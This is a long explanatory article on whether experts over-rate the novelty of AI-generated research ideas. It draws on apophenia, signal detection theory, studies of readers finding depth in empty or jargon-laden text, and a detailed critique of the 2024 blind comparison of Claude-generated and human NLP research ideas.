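# Do expert raters see depth that is not there in AI-generated research ideas?

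## What it means for a rater to see depth that is not there

Large language models (LLMs) can now write research ideas, which are short proposals for studies that nobody has yet carried out, with a problem, a method and some reason to expect a result. To evaluate these ideas, researchers ask experts to score them on qualities such as novelty, feasibility and likely impact, often mixing them with ideas by human researchers. In some of these studies, including a blind comparison from 2024, the experts scored the AI ideas as more novel than the human ones.

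Such a result is hard to interpret because a novelty score depends on the reader as well as the text. An expert may give a proposal 8 out of 10 because the idea is new, because they never read the older paper that contains the method, or because they took a vague paragraph and, without noticing, worked out a good version of it. The difference matters in practice because most automated research systems include some kind of novelty check, according to *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (2026), and the outcome of that check determines which ideas receive computing time and human attention.

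### Apophenia, and how far the analogy goes

Apophenia is the tendency to perceive meaningful connections between unrelated things. The German psychiatrist Klaus Conrad coined the term in a 1958 book on the early stages of schizophrenia. He based the book on his observations of 107 soldiers with schizophrenia in 1941 and 1942 (Sass, 2007, in *Anthology of German Psychiatric Texts*). In the first stage he described, the trema, the patient is tense and the surroundings seem strange. In the apophanic phase that follows, ordinary things take on abnormal significance and the patient feels at the centre of events. *Do delusions have and give meaning?* explains that the new meaning comes as a revelation, an "aha" experience that relieves the earlier dread.

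An essay by Conrad in the same anthology describes a twenty-year-old soldier who took a hospital nurse for his cousin. He knew his cousin was taller and blonde, but concluded that she had probably dyed her hair to deceive him. In Conrad's analysis, one feature of the nurse's face had come to dominate and the others had faded, so the soldier mistook a similarity for an identity. Conrad pointed out that healthy people briefly make the same mistake when they see a stranger at a distance or in twilight, or when they are anxiously expecting someone.

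In everyday use, "apophenia" is closer to those healthy mistakes. Slate (2014) used it for hearing whispers in radio static and seeing the Virgin Mary in grilled cheese, and judged most such false positives benign. Personality psychologists treat apophenia as a trait that varies across the general population. In *The neuromodulator of exploration*, Colin DeYoung connects it with openness to experience and a readiness to detect patterns that can lead people to over-interpret coincidences and sensory noise.

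Applying the word to people who rate research ideas is an analogy, not a diagnosis. The analogy is imperfect because a research proposal, unlike radio static, combines real concepts, and the connections it asserts between them may well exist. Generous reading is also a normal part of academic work, and an expert who repairs a clumsy sentence or supplies an obvious missing step is reading well. The philosopher Neil Levy (2023) argues that a reader's attitude rightly affects how good an argument seems, sometimes decisively.

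A rater who sees depth that is not there is over-reading, or crediting an idea with depth or content that its text does not contain. In *The Guru Effect* (2010), Dan Sperber describes a related effect, in which readers of admired and obscure thinkers "judge profound what they have failed to grasp". He explains it partly by trust in authority. A rater who does not know the author cannot have that trust in the same form, although technical vocabulary and the layout of a scientific paper may still give the rater some trust in the text.

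Raters who agree may still both be seeing depth that is not there. *Creative, yet not unique?* (Rominger, Papousek and colleagues) found that more creative people perceived more meanings in random arrangements, and that these meanings were "non-unique", meaning other people saw them too. Believers in the paranormal also reported idiosyncratic ones. The study did not test research proposals, but if something similar holds for them, two inventive experts could find the same promising idea in a thin text because they had similar training.

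### Judged novelty and verified novelty

Judged novelty is the score a rater gives for how new an idea seems. An idea has verified novelty if a deliberate search finds no prior art, meaning earlier work that already contains the idea or its main parts.

Some questionnaires explicitly tie novelty to what the rater has seen before. In an experiment on ideas for consumer products, *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) asked evaluators how novel each idea appeared "relative to other products you have seen". An evaluator who has seen few products will find more of the ideas new. The human ideas averaged 40.6% of the maximum novelty score, against 36.7% for OpenAI's GPT-4 without examples and 36.1% for GPT-4 with a few examples in its instructions. Raters therefore don't always judge AI ideas to be more novel than human ones. The result varies with the kind of idea, the model and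 the people who supply the human ideas.

*InsightPro* (2026) scores "contribution" and "conceptual novelty" separately. A judge scores contribution by comparing the proposal with the literature, but scores conceptual novelty without a search, asking only whether the proposal offers an inspiring new perspective. A proposal can therefore score well on conceptual novelty while repeating a published result that the judge does not know about.

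A new idea can also be wrong. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, distinguishes "novelty-as-judged" from "novelty-as-valid", which requires an idea to prove both new and true after testing. That is a stricter standard than verified novelty, because an idea may be wrong even if no search finds it in earlier work. Some ideas have gone unpublished because anyone who knew the field could see they would fail.

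Usefulness and depth also differ from newness. A hospital may learn a great deal by applying a standard statistical method to its own records, even though the idea is old. Depth, which is harder to define, is roughly how much an idea explains or connects once its terms are spelled out. Readers can easily mistake difficult language for depth, and rating forms sometimes encourage this mistake. *Evaluating Novelty in AI-Generated Research Plans Using Multi-Workflow LLM Pipelines* (2026) gave six experts a definition of novelty that included divergence from the standard literature but also "sophistication and cross-domain elements". An expert who follows that definition will rate an old idea as more novel if it is presented elaborately.

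Reviewers can judge presentation separately from expected success when the form asks about each. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), reviewers who were not told whether an idea came from a person or a machine scored AI proposals only 4 points below research papers from 2026 on presentation, but 20 points below them on expected success. The blinding was imperfect, since the reviewers marked 86% of the AI proposals as AI-generated, compared with 39% of the papers.

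Verified novelty also has weaknesses. A search can show that an idea is old, but finding no source may only mean that the searcher used the wrong words. People disagree even when they have the right papers. For *Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas* (2025), two of its authors judged ideas against the most relevant papers, but sometimes drew on wider knowledge of the field because those papers were not enough. They then judged 51 ideas as either novel or not novel, using only the supplied papers. In four of the eight disagreements they examined, one expert had overlooked a detail in a paper. In two, the experts differed over whether a subtle contribution counted as new. They left no comments on the other two.

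A proposal usually makes several claims, some old and some new, so a single verdict on the whole doesn't show which claims the judge was reacting to. *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* therefore checks each claim separately against earlier work.

### Four explanations of a high novelty score

When a rater gives an AI idea a high novelty score, at least four things might have happened.

- **The idea is new.** The rater read it correctly.
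- **The rater does not know the prior art.** The idea is intelligible and perhaps good, but somebody published it before, possibly in a neighbouring field or under another name.
- **The rater over-read.** The text leaves gaps, such as a mechanism it names without describing, and the rater's own expertise fills them. The score then belongs to the completed version in the rater's head.
- **The score is noise that selection has made look large.** Ratings vary for reasons unrelated to the idea, and someone has drawn attention to the top scorers.

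The last of these needs a little arithmetic. Suppose that ideas in a pool average 5 out of 10, that their real merits vary with a standard deviation of 1, and that each rating adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. If merits and errors both follow a bell curve, the score to expect from a fresh rater is

expected second score = mean + r × (first score − mean),

where r is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between ideas. Here r is 1/(1 + 1), or one half. The best-scoring of ten such ideas will have a first score of about 7.2 on average, and a fresh rater will give it about 6.1. The idea has not changed. It reached the top partly on merit and partly because its error happened to be favourable, and the second rater's error has no reason to be favourable again. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. If the ideas did not differ in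 merit at all, r would be zero and the winner would fall all the way back to 5.

Noise of this kind inflates the scores of winners. It does not explain a systematic gap between the averages of two complete groups, because errors in both directions largely cancel. The exception is when the members of one group were chosen by the same scores that the study reports. A different kind of selection can produce a real gap. If a developer generates thousands of ideas and submits only the best few, while each human author writes one, the raters are comparing the top of a large pool with an ordinary sample. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026), a survey of evaluation methods, therefore recommends that comparisons with experts report how many ideas a system generated and how the researchers selected from them.

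Four tests help to tell the explanations apart. The first is a search for prior art. The second is execution, in which someone carries out the project. This allows a comparison between the score for the finished work (the execution score) and the score for the written proposal (the ideation score). The third uses decoy ideas, which the organisers know to be old or empty and mix in with the real ones. The fourth is a repeat rating, in which the same rater or a new one scores the same text again.

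| Explanation | Prior-art search | Execution | Decoy | Repeat rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The idea is new | Finds no close match | Still looks new when finished, but may fail | Rater gives decoys low scores | Stays high, also with raters who know the field |
| Rater does not know the prior art | Finds the source | May work well, as it may have before | Old ideas from unfamiliar fields pass; empty ones do not | High again from the same rater; lower from someone who knows the source |
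| Rater over-read | Often unclear, because the text is too vague to match | Score falls when someone must specify the missing parts | Fluent but empty items score high | Often high again, though raters may describe different ideas |
| Noise plus selection | Top scorers are new about as often as the rest | Score falls towards the average | Decoys reach the top by chance as often as real ideas do | Falls towards the average |

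A fall from ideation score to execution score fits over-reading, but it fits noise plus selection equally well. An experimenter can separate the two by having new raters score the original proposals. Regression to the mean will appear in that second round, before any idea is executed, while over-reading may well persist. Human-written ideas that went through the same selection and execution provide another check, because regression to the mean should lower their scores too.

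Execution is also an imperfect test of over-reading, because the person who carries out a vague proposal has to complete it, and a capable person may complete it well. The project can then succeed because of content that the proposal never had. A simple safeguard is to ask raters to describe the new element in a sentence or two before they give a score. If five raters name five different elements, the text probably didn't express any of them clearly.

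The explanations can all apply to the same proposal. It may make one new claim and one old claim that the rater did not recognise as old, score half a point too high by chance, and leave the reader to imagine how its hardest step would work.

### Sensitivity and criterion

A rater who often calls old ideas new may be bad at telling the two apart, or may be quick to say "new". Signal detection theory measures these separately. It assumes that each idea gives the rater a feeling of newness, which varies in strength from idea to idea, and that the rater says "new" whenever the feeling exceeds the rater's own threshold, called the criterion. Sensitivity is how much stronger the feeling is, on average, for new ideas than for old ones.

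Let H be the share of new ideas that the rater calls new, and F the share of old ideas that the rater calls new. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.80) is about 0.84. A d′ of zero means the rater cannot tell new from old. A negative c means the rater leans towards "new", and a positive c means the rater leans towards "old". Some publications drop the minus sign in its formula, which reverses the meaning of c.

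Suppose a rater calls 80% of new ideas new, but also calls 60% of old ideas new. Then d′ is 0.84 − 0.25, or about 0.59, and c is about −0.55. The organisers then ask the rater to be strict, and the rater calls only 50% of the new ideas and 27% of the old ones new. Now d′ is about 0.61 and c is about 0.31. The rater's criterion is much stricter, but the rater tells new ideas from old ones about as well as before.

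The published results might give a reader a different impression, because if half the ideas in the pool are new, the lenient rater calls 70% of the pool new and the strict one about 39%. Strictness doesn't help much when few of the ideas are new. Suppose 20 of 100 ideas are new. The lenient rater calls 64 new, and 16 of those are. The strict rater calls about 32 new, and 10 of those are, so about two thirds of the ideas that pass the stricter test are still old.

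Such shifts are common in other kinds of expert judgement. Stanislaw and Todorov cite research in which instructions about reasonable doubt changed how willing jurors were to convict without changing how well they told guilty defendants from innocent ones. They also describe radiologists who classified the same X-rays differently, partly because they used different criteria.

Over-reading can lower either the measured bar or d′. If fluent prose makes every proposal feel newer by the same amount, H and F both rise and the calculated bar falls, even though the rater never decided to be lenient. If the prose mainly makes old or empty proposals feel newer, old and new ideas feel more alike and d′ falls. These measures describe the pattern of errors, but finding the cause takes another experiment, such as rewriting the same ideas in plainer language.

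*Apophenia as the disposition to false positives* (Blain, DeYoung and colleagues, 2020) measured how often people report something that is absent. One sample of 1,193 people identified digits, read emotions and interpreted other minds; another of 195 people listened for sounds and judged associations between words. People who scored higher on openness made more false positives, as did people who scored higher on psychoticism, a tendency towards mild versions of psychotic experience. These links held whether or not the analysis controlled for intelligence. Neither trait was linked to false negatives. If people high on these traits simply needed less evidence to report a signal, they should also have missed fewer real ones, so the results suggest that they were somewhat worse at telling signals from noise, at least on average. None of the tasks involved research proposals, so the study supports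 the general idea of a disposition to false positives but leaves open whether open-minded scientists overrate ideas.

The formulas assume that the two sets of feelings follow bell curves of equal width. If they do not, d′ changes as the bar moves. Graded scores can avoid this problem. A ten-point novelty scale has nine places to set the bar, and plotting H against F for all nine gives a curve. The area under the curve measures sensitivity without depending on where any one rater sets the bar. Another method, which needs no bar, is to show raters a new idea and an old one side by side and ask which is new.

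All of these methods need ideas whose status the organisers already know. The signal detection entry in OECS, the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, gives the example of a memory test in which someone studies 25 faces, sees the same 25 again and says "yes" to each. The person may have a perfect memory, or no memory and a habit of saying yes, and the test would need unfamiliar faces to distinguish the two. Similarly, ratings of AI ideas of unknown origin can't distinguish a panel that recognises depth from one that habitually reports it, until somebody searches for the ideas' sources or adds decoys.

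## Experiments in which readers found depth in empty text

Psychologists have studied over-reading by showing people text that has no content, or text with an empty part added. Any depth readers report in the empty part must come from the readers themselves. Most participants were students or members of the public, but a few experiments also included people with relevant expertise.

### Random sentences and a meaningless lecture

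Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2015), in *On the reception and detection of pseudo-profound bullshit*, took sentences from two websites that combine impressive words at random while keeping the grammar correct. One example is "Imagination is inside exponential space time events". In the first of four studies, 280 undergraduates rated ten such sentences from 1 ("not at all profound") to 5 ("very profound"). The average rating was 2.6, between "somewhat" and "fairly" profound. More than a quarter of the students averaged above 3, and only 18% averaged below 2.

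The other three studies used American online workers. In one, 187 people also rated real posts by the wellness author Deepak Chopra, which the researchers had chosen for their vagueness. The posts averaged 2.77 and the random sentences 2.46. People who gave high ratings to one set usually gave high ratings to the other (correlation 0.88).

Readers may rate an empty sentence highly because they rate statements generously in general or because they can't tell empty statements from meaningful ones. To separate the two, the researchers added motivational quotations in plain language, such as "A wet person does not fear the rain", and mundane statements, such as "Newborn babies require constant attention". Among 114 people, the quotations averaged 3.05, the random sentences and Chopra posts together 2.72, and the mundane statements 1.44. The ratings for the random sentences and Chopra posts were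 therefore much closer to those for the quotations than to those for the mundane statements. In the last study, the quotations had a larger lead, averaging 3.13 compared with 2.29 for random sentences.

Leniency explained part of the error. Twenty-two people gave unusually high ratings to the mundane statements, and they also rated the vague ones higher than other participants did. The evidence on sensitivity was weaker. In the third study, people who did well on a test of common reasoning errors distinguished quotations from vague sentences more sharply in their ratings. In the fourth, that link was significant only when the researchers excluded people who knew who Chopra was.

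These studies can't show whether experts would do better, because no one is an expert in random spiritual sentences. The closest thing to a measure of expertise was whether participants had heard of Chopra. Those who had gave lower ratings in the second study, but not reliably in the third or fourth.

Armstrong (1980) describes the Dr Fox experiment, which Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly published in 1973. An actor with an invented but impressive biography lectured on "Mathematical Game Theory as Applied to Physician Education". His lecture consisted of double talk, contradictions and irrelevant jokes. The 55 listeners, across three occasions, were highly educated social workers, psychologists, psychiatrists, educators and administrators. In questionnaires, they described the lecture as clear and stimulating, and none realised it was nonsense. Many probably knew a good deal about education, but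 Armstrong lists no game theorists among them.

A later experiment varied the content of a lecture and how engagingly the lecturer delivered it. According to the abstract, which Discover's *Boys and girls, please open your textbooks to page 69* quotes, the 207 students gave higher ratings to lectures with more content only when the delivery was dull. Engaging lectures got higher ratings overall, but students who saw them also did better on a test of the material, so the higher ratings were partly deserved.

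The original finding is also disputed. Naftulin and his co-authors claimed that an expressive speaker could seduce an audience into believing it had learned something significant. Peer and Babad repeated the study with the original video in *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited* and rejected that interpretation. People can call a talk clear and stimulating without claiming to have learned from it, and a rating form that asks only for a general impression may not capture that difference.

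### Where expertise protected readers

The mathematician Kimmo Eriksson suspected that researchers who know little mathematics are too impressed by it. *The nonsense math effect* (Eriksson, 2012) tested this on 200 people, recruited online, who reported having a postgraduate degree and experience of reading research. They read two real abstracts, one about food sharing among foragers in the Torres Strait and one about the job prospects of former prisoners. One of the two, chosen at random, had an added sentence presenting an equation from an unrelated paper on reaction times. Participants scored the quality of each piece of research from 0 to 100.

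On average, the meaningless equation raised an abstract's score by 4.7 points. The effect depended on the reader's degree:

| Field of degree | Readers | Average gain from the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |

Only the last two gains were statistically significant. The most experienced readers, who had read more than 100 research reports, showed an effect at least as strong as those who had read 10 to 100.

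Both abstracts came from the social sciences, so readers with degrees in the humanities and social science were probably closer to the subject than the mathematicians and engineers. Yet they rated an abstract higher when it included the one sentence they were least equipped to judge. An expert rating a research idea may be in the same position if the idea borrows a method from another field. Eriksson did not test whether mathematical training itself caused the difference between the groups, and the result comes from a single experiment.

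Weisberg and colleagues (2008) tested experts more directly. They described findings from psychology, such as the "curse of knowledge", in which people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation for this effect was that people have trouble taking another person's point of view. The bad one was circular because it only restated that people make more mistakes when judging what others know. Some participants also read that brain scans linked the effect to circuits in the frontal lobe, which added nothing to either explanation.

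The irrelevant neuroscience made bad explanations more satisfying to 81 novices and to 22 students in a cognitive neuroscience class, but not to 48 neuroscience experts. The experts found good explanations less satisfying when the explanations included it. *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) describes these results from the original study, which it repeated with changes.

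Other researchers have reproduced the effect of neuroscience text on non-experts. Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues (2015) found it in college students for both good and circular explanations, and adding brain images had no further effect. A meta-analysis of 60 experiments, which Väth and colleagues cite, found a mild effect among laypeople. The evidence for images is weaker. Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013) tried to build on an earlier report that brain images make claims more credible, but failed. They then ran ten experiments with nearly 2,000 people, described in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*.

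The effect may not extend reliably to other sciences. *Does Reductive Information Increase Satisfaction With Scientific Explanations?* (Wilson, Lonergan and colleagues, 2025) tested irrelevant jargon from a more basic science, such as chemistry in an explanation of a biological event. Three preregistered experiments, some using the original materials, did not reproduce the preference for such explanations. The researchers suggest that the effect may be weaker than thought and may be changing over time.

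Väth and colleagues analysed ratings from 430 people with six levels of education, including 84 with a PhD or an academic post in neuroscience or a related field. People with little expertise rated explanations higher when they contained irrelevant neuroscience, and this effect shrank as expertise increased. The experts rated bad explanations lower when they contained irrelevant neuroscience.

The neuroscientists could evidently ignore a decorative brain scan, but they were less good at the more basic task of telling an explanation from a restatement. On a scale from −3 to 3, participants overall gave good explanations an average of 0.89 and circular ones 0.20. The gap did not grow significantly with expertise, and some experienced academics gave circular explanations a 2 or a 3.

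*Does expertise moderate the seductive allure of reductive explanations?* (2019) found a much larger gap among 580 people with graduate training in philosophy or one of six sciences. Väth and colleagues report that these participants rated good explanations 1.53 on average and bad ones −0.66. The two studies used different samples and materials, so it is hard to say how well experts in general detect an empty explanation. In the study by Väth and colleagues, ratings varied about as much between topics as between good and bad explanations. In their classroom version of the experiment, a clear preference for the good explanation emerged only after about 400 ratings, so the average from a small panel may be misleading.

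### How a reader fills the gaps

Readers who see depth in empty text probably start by assuming that the author meant something. Pennycook and colleagues point out that correct grammar implies an intention to communicate, and that participants may expect any sentence in a psychology study to have a meaning. They also cite a theory that people must accept a statement to understand it, and can doubt it only afterwards, with extra effort. On that theory, a tired or hurried reader would be less likely to question an empty sentence.

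Readers can interpret vague statements in a way that fits them. In a 1949 experiment that Pennycook and colleagues describe, the psychologist Bertram Forer gave every student in a class the same sketch of general personality statements, taken from an astrology book, and told them it was personal. Each student accepted at least 8 of the 13 statements as accurate.

Readers may credit an author with the best of several possible meanings, or trust that a meaning exists when they can't think of one. Cruz and Lombrozo, in *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, found evidence for the second response in nine experiments with 6,698 members of the public. One circular explanation was that some candy sparks when crushed because crushing it can result in visible light. Adding jargon, in this case "charged leptons collide", made such explanations more satisfying but no easier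 to understand. Participants also saw fewer gaps in circular explanations that contained jargon. Even invented words such as "dryholysis" had this effect.

Jargon made the source seem more expert whether the explanation was circular or complete, but it made only the circular ones more satisfying, so trust in the author's expertise does not fully explain the result. The researchers concluded that readers notice a gap in the explanation and assume the jargon fills it. Reviewers of a research proposal may do something similar when they assume an untested method will work.

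These participants were laypeople, and experts may make a different mistake. A layperson who reads that "base excision repair mechanisms" connect scented candles to cancer can only assume that the phrase explains the connection. A molecular biologist might think of a plausible mechanism and then forget that the text never described it. The biologist's mistake is closer to the over-reading that would affect expert ratings of AI ideas, but none of the experiments here tested for it directly.

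Finally, readers may mistake fluency for quality, whether fluency means that a text is easy to read or that it sounds accomplished. Adding jargon to a circular explanation often made it harder to understand but more satisfying, so the cause there can't be ease of reading and is more likely a professional tone. Language models also tend to overrate pseudo-profound sentences, which is a concern when they are used as judges.

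Asking readers to explain the text themselves reduces the effect. In one of Cruz and Lombrozo's experiments, participants rated a circular explanation, wrote their own, and then rated the original again. Ratings fell for explanations with jargon and rose slightly for those without it. Asking for an explanation may not work as well for technical claims outside the reader's knowledge. PsyPost's *Explanatory reflection reduces pseudo-profound bullshit receptivity, study finds* quotes a researcher who warned that people who feel unable to judge a claim may rely on what a perceived expert says about it, even if they think hard.

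### AI-assisted prose as a signal of quality

Judging research partly by its prose was once a reasonable shortcut, because sophisticated writing took skill and effort. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, found that LLMs have undermined this shortcut. They analysed 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before journal review) and 28,000 peer review reports. Scientists who adopted LLMs for drafting produced between 23.7% and 89.3% more papers, depending on their field and background. LLM use also reversed the relationship between complex writing and quality, and many of the new manuscripts were "linguistically complex but substantively underwhelming".

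A reviewer who still treats complex writing as a good sign would now tend to favour weaker LLM-assisted papers. However, the finding concerns finished manuscripts and does not establish that reviewers make this mistake. Style could plausibly matter more in judging research ideas, which have no results to weigh against the prose.

### Illusions of understanding

In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett warn more broadly that scientists who rely on AI tools may believe they understand a phenomenon better than they do. Scientists may also think they are exploring every testable hypothesis when they are considering only those that suit the tools, and may wrongly assume that the tools' output reflects no particular standpoint. As a result, scientists could produce more research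 but understand less.

One reply is that scientists have always relied on other people's understanding. Cruz and Lombrozo start from the same point, which they call the division of cognitive labour. They note that nobody can hold all of human knowledge, so people have to learn whom to trust. A biologist who uses a statistical method they can't derive is under no illusion, as long as they know they can't derive it and someone else can check the method.

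The reply is good where such checks exist, but weaker for a new research idea, because nobody may understand the missing step. Readers may also fail to notice what they don't understand. In Cruz and Lombrozo's last experiment, participants who read explanations with jargon and then wrote their own without reproducing it were especially poor at predicting how good other people would find their explanations. Messeri and Crockett, however, warn of a risk without measuring how often scientists fall into it.

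### The limit of the analogy

Pennycook's sentences and the Dr Fox lecture were empty by design, so any depth people found in them was an error. AI research ideas usually have some content, so an expert who sees promise in one may be right. The experiments therefore make it plausible that experts read too much into AI ideas, but they don't show how much this affects any idea's score.

The studies by Eriksson and Weisberg are closer to the case of AI ideas, because they added an empty element to text that otherwise had content. The effects were modest. In Eriksson's study, the equation raised scores by an average of 6.6 points out of 100 among readers from the humanities and social science, and the difference varied between readers with a standard deviation of about 21 points. Cruz and Lombrozo found that added jargon gave no benefit to an explanation that already described each step between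 cause and effect. If the same holds for research proposals, over-reading should mostly inflate the scores of proposals that don't specify their central mechanism.

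## The 2024 blind comparison of AI and human research ideas

Unlike those experiments, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) used research ideas. It was the first direct comparison between ideas from an AI system and ideas from expert researchers. More than 100 specialists in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language, took part. The reviewers scored the AI ideas as more novel. The system ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024 that newer models have long since overtaken, so the scores are out of date, but researchers still use the study's methods.

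### Where the ideas came from

All the ideas were about prompting, meaning better ways to word or sequence the instructions given to a language model. The researchers chose this area because prompting projects need little computing power, and they wanted others to be able to carry out the ideas later. They set seven topics: social bias, coding, safety, multilingual tasks, factual accuracy, mathematics and uncertainty. Each human idea had an AI counterpart on the same topic, so a preference for certain topics could not explain a difference in scores.

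The 49 human writers, 36 of them PhD students, had published an average of 12 papers each. They had ten days to write one idea for $300, and the five ideas that reviewers scored highest earned another $1,000 each. The writers promised not to use AI tools and spent an average of 5.5 hours on the task.

The AI system first searched Semantic Scholar, an academic search engine, for up to 120 papers on the topic. It then wrote 4,000 short "seed" ideas per topic. Its instructions listed the titles of earlier ideas to avoid and, half of the time, included ten of the retrieved papers. A program discarded any seed idea whose similarity to an earlier one was above 0.8, on a scale where 1 means identical. Only about 200 of the 4,000 remained. Even that number overstates how many were distinct, because "Quantum Superposition Confidence Prompting" and "Quantum Superposition Prompting" had a similarity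 of 0.77 and were counted as different ideas.

Claude expanded the surviving ideas into full proposals and compared each with the ten most relevant papers it could find. This novelty check and a feasibility check together removed only about 1% of the proposals. This low rate is weak evidence that the rest were new. *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* applied the study's novelty check to a different set of ideas. The check rejected all 17 that human annotators judged already done, but also 24 of the 28 they confirmed as novel.

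Finally, Claude ranked the proposals in a five-round tournament. In each round, it compared pairs of proposals with similar numbers of wins and chose the better one in each pair. The researchers had tested this ranker on pairs of papers submitted to ICLR, a major AI conference, where it picked the accepted paper over the rejected one 71.4% of the time.

Reviewers saw 49 ideas from each of three conditions: the human ideas, the AI ideas the tournament ranked highest, and AI ideas the study's first author picked by hand from the same pool. About a third of the hand-picked ideas were also in the tournament set, so the two AI results are not independent.

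### How the study hid the source

Every proposal followed the same template, from a problem statement through a method and experiment plan to a fallback plan. A language model then rewrote all the proposals in the same format and tone (style normalisation). Its instructions allowed changes to wording and layout but not content, and the first author compared each rewritten human proposal with the original. In a small check, experts who tried to tell the AI ideas from the human ones were right 50% of the time, no better than chance.

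A small check can miss a modest ability to tell AI ideas from human ones. If experts could identify the source 60% of the time, they would still get half or fewer of 40 guesses right in about one in eight such checks.

Some differences also remained after the rewriting. The AI proposals averaged 1,186 words and the human ones 902. Differences in naming remained too, because the rewriting model had instructions not to rename any method. In the four randomly chosen pairs of proposals that Si and colleagues published in full, the AI methods are called Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification, Linguistic Pivot Constellation, Semantic Divergence Minimization and Temporal Dependency Unfolding. The human titles are plainer, such as "Modular Calibration for Long-form Answers" and "LLM Directed Retrieval Querying for Improving Factuality". A coined name can make a method sound more established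 or distinctive than its description does, and experiments by Cruz and Lombrozo suggest that readers may assume such terms fill a gap in an explanation.

*Blind Variation, Selective Retention* (2026) removed names. Claude Opus 5 rewrote a summary of each proposed method in a uniform style, and five PhD-level researchers rated how non-obvious the method was. Short summaries probably also reduce differences in length. However, the researchers were rating Claude's account of the idea, which may be clearer or vaguer than the original.

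Blinding may also be harder with newer models. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (2026), four expert reviewers correctly identified 79% of AI-written proposals and 72% of human-written ones. Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT Pro 5.5 identified all 32 correctly. This study and the 2024 one differ in both field and models, so comparing them can't show which difference made the source easier to spot. Even so, a check from 2024 isn't enough to establish that blinding works in a new study, particularly one that uses language models as judges.

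If some reviewers in 2024 recognised the AI ideas, this could have raised or lowered the scores. A reviewer who distrusted AI would have marked the ideas down, which would make the study's result an underestimate.

### The novelty scores

The 79 reviewers wrote 298 reviews, two to four for each idea. Most were PhD students, and 72 had reviewed for major AI conferences or journals before. The review form defined novelty as being creative, differing from existing work and bringing fresh insights. On the ten-point novelty scale, a 5 meant an idea differed from existing ones but not enough for a new paper, and a 6 meant the difference was probably enough. The form encouraged reviewers to search for related work but did not require it. Each review included five scores with written reasons and took an average of 32 minutes.

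Human ideas averaged 4.84 for novelty, compared with 5.64 for the AI ideas from the tournament and 5.81 for the hand-picked AI ideas. The 0.8-point gap between the human and tournament ideas is a little under half a standard deviation. If the scores followed bell curves, a randomly chosen score for a tournament idea would be higher than one for a human idea about 62% of the time.

The researchers calculated the gap in several ways because the 298 reviews are not independent. If four reviewers each give the same AI idea a 9, an analysis of individual reviews counts four observations in favour of AI, although they all concern one idea. Averaging the scores for each idea first counts each idea once. A third method compares each reviewer's average for AI ideas with the same reviewer's average for human ideas, so that a reviewer's general leniency doesn't affect the gap. A mixed-effects model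 estimates the influence of ideas, reviewers and topics together.

| What counts as one observation | Novelty gap, tournament AI ideas | Novelty gap, hand-picked AI ideas |
|---|---|---|
| A review | 0.80 (p < 0.01) | 0.97 (p < 0.01) |
| An idea | 0.76 (p = 0.03) | 0.92 (p < 0.01) |
| A reviewer | 0.94 (p < 0.01) | 0.86 (p < 0.01) |
| Mixed-effects model | 0.76 (p = 0.02) | 0.90 (p < 0.01) |

The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the groups did not really differ. The methods give nearly the same estimate of the gap but differ in how uncertain that estimate is. For the tournament ideas, the mixed-effects model gives a 95% confidence interval from about 0.1 to 1.4 points, so the true gap could be trivial or substantial.

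The choice of unit did change the result for excitement, another of the five scores. The tournament ideas scored significantly higher than the human ideas when each review counted as one data point (p = 0.04), but not when each idea did (p = 0.08). Feasibility and expected effectiveness showed no significant difference under any of the first three methods.

These calculations account for luck and general leniency, but they can't detect a tendency to score one kind of text more generously. If a reviewer sees elaborate proposals as more novel than plain ones, and the AI proposals are more elaborate, the bias remains even when the AI and human scores being compared come from that same reviewer. The results also generalise only to other ideas from the same system, because all the AI ideas came from one model with one set of instructions, while the human ideas came from 49 people.

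### From "rated more novel" to "more novel"

The New Atlas headline *AIs generate more novel and exciting research ideas than human experts* omits the word "rated". The paper usually includes it, but at one point also states that LLM ideas "can be more novel". That conclusion also requires that the human ideas fairly represent what researchers can produce and that a higher score reflects something new in the proposal.

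The human ideas were probably not the writers' best. Thirty-seven of the 49 writers thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they placed it in about the top 43% of ideas they had worked on. In the mixed-effects model, the standard deviation of novelty between ideas is about 0.64 points, after allowing for differences between reviewers. If novelty follows a bell curve, and if writers rank their ideas as reviewers would for novelty, then moving from the top 43% to the top 10% would add roughly 0.7 points, nearly the whole gap between AI and human ideas. The second assumption is doubtful, since a researcher may value an unoriginal idea that works well, so the true effect could be much smaller.

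The researchers recognised this problem and planned a comparison with papers accepted at a later conference. They generated and stored AI ideas for it in July 2024, before the conference announced its papers. *IdeaTaste* has since made a comparison of this kind, in which eleven reviewers assessed 192 documents, half of them AI proposals and half papers from 2026.

A related objection is that each human contributed one idea, while the AI ideas were the best of a large pool. The tournament chose 49 from roughly 1,400 distinct ideas, about 200 for each of seven topics. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* therefore describes the study as comparing two processes for generating and selecting ideas.

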